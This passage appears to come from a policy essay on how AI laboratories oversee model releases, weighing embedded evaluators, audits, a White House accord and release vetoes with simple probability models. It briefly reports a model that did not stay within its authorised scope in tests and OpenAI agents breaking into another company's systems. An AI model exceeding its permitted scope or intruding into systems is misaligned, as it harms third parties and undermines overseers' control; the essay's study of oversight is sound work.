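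The argument is serious, because a pause by one company may only change who releases a dangerous model first. But acting on it makes failures at different companies more dependent on each other. Suppose each of four companies has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model on its own initiative. If they decide independently, the chance that all four release one is about 0.0006%. If instead each of the others has a 50% chance of following once any company releases one, the chance that all four do so rises to about 2.5%, and the average number of dangerous releases more than doubles, from 0.2 to 0.47.

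Anthropic's rule that the board and trust must approve a case based on competitors puts extra scrutiny where it is most needed. But Anthropic's own staff write the comparison with competitors. They will often have to guess at what rivals have built and how well it is protected, and Anthropic concedes it may not have enough information to tell whether its conditions for a delay apply. An outside body that could examine several laboratories would give the trustees a better basis for refusing.

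### The model OpenAI did not release

There is also evidence that a laboratory's internal checks can stop a product. In September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is evidence that competitive pressure does not always prevail, and that functions inside a company can do more than approve what its leaders want. It is also a rare public example of a blocked product.

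This is only one case, though, and an easier one than some. A model that exceeds its instructions causes problems for paying customers, so caution and commercial interest were roughly aligned. The decision also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, so another incident would have been especially damaging. A harder test would be a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people.

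It would help to know who objected first. If the developers' own tests persuaded the leaders at once, the case shows that the first line worked, but it is weak evidence about the layers above it. If the leaders wanted to go ahead and the board committee stopped them, the case would be much better evidence for stacking functions.

### The additions of 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories to have embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside the company could watch tests as they happen, talk to junior staff and see results that never reach a report. That would address the biggest shared weakness in the release just described, which is that every later function relied on one set of results.

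Embedding evaluators in a laboratory has its own risks. Evaluators have a reason to stay on good terms with the laboratory if it pays them, chooses their projects and can end the arrangement. After working alongside the developers for a year, they may also come to see the same things as normal. If several laboratories choose the same organisation, it will become a shared dependency, as Irregular did.

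Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty cannot be dropped because a rival has been careless. If the law covers a laboratory's main rivals, they all bear the cost, which makes it one of the few additions that could weaken competitive pressure itself. But annual audits are slow for this industry. At the rate Gomez and colleagues give, about three major models would come out between audits, so the audits are better suited to governance and security than to clearing particular models. Their independence will depend partly on who selects the auditor and whether the auditor can look beyond the records the laboratory offers.

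The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already has a board committee on safety, so the auditor would be the more useful addition there. Signing together may make the companies worry less about acting alone, but each would need a way to check whether the others comply.

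The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, instead requires a company to decide who is responsible for assuring its board that it manages severe risks properly. Gomez and colleagues note that the company may choose how to organise this. One company could appoint auditors with full access to its records and another could give the job to an existing team, and both might comply.

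### Which addition helps most

A simple model shows why the choice matters. Suppose a laboratory can release a dangerous model only if three people all approve, and each relies on the laboratory's own report about it. If the report omits the danger, they all approve. If the report includes it, each person wrongly approves 10% of the time in ordinary conditions and 60% of the time when a rival is about to release something similar, which happens a quarter of the time. In either situation, the three judge independently.

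The table gives the chance that the dangerous model gets out. The evaluator with separate tests finds half of the dangers the report omits and tells the others about them. A reviewer who is free of the pressure wrongly approves 10% of the time whatever the rival does.

| Addition to the three approvers | Report omits 20% of dangers | Report omits 2% of dangers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 7.4% |
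| A fourth approver of the same kind | 22.6% | 5.2% |
| An evaluator with separate tests but no power to stop | 14.9% | 6.4% |
| A fourth approver who is free of the pressure | 20.4% | 2.5% |
| An evaluator with separate tests, power to stop and no pressure | 10.5% | 1.5% |

Separate tests help most when the laboratory's reports are poor. If the reports are good, the main problem is that people approve dangers they know about, so someone who can resist the pressure to release is more valuable than separate tests, and an evaluator who can only advise adds less than another ordinary approver. The incidents of 2026 included both kinds of failure. Nobody at Irregular or its clients knew that the test environment was open to the internet, but staff at OpenAI saw warnings and let the tests continue.

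### What more independence would cost

Separate funding would weaken the pressure on reviewers to please the laboratory. Anthropic wants to avoid reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies, but this still allows a reviewer who earns most of its income from them. The laboratories could instead pay into a common fund and let someone with no interest in any release assign the evaluators. A laboratory could then no longer pick people who already know its systems, and evaluators might spend their first weeks learning what an employee could have told them. Every laboratory would also depend on the same fund.

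Evaluators with direct access to data depend less on the laboratory's summaries, but each person with access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) is another possible route for theft. Evaluators can learn a lot from partial access. Gomez and colleagues describe how OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. Evaluators could also choose at random which records to inspect, so that the laboratory could not prepare a favourable selection.

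Having evaluators use different methods is probably the cheapest improvement. If the laboratory relies on test scores, an outside evaluator could start from incident records and trace how staff handled the last 20 serious alerts. A second evaluator could use a different AI model to search the logs, though models from different companies often make similar mistakes. Coordination will be weaker, though. The board will receive findings that are hard to combine, and someone will have to work out whether two evaluators disagree or examined different things. Schuett's shared vocabulary would help, provided evaluators don't also use it as the list of what to test.

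The power to veto a release is the most valuable addition when people know about a danger and go ahead anyway, but it also causes the most friction. If each reviewer would wrongly block 5% of safe releases and their errors are independent, three reviewers with vetoes will block about 14% of safe releases and four will block about 19%. Staff may also tell an evaluator less if a careless remark could delay their work by months.

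A temporary stop would be a reasonable compromise. An evaluator could hold up a release for, say, 30 days, and only the board could lift the hold sooner, after giving its reasons in writing. Thirty days is too short for a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks, but long enough to repeat a disputed test. The process would also leave a record of who knew about the danger and who decided to go ahead.
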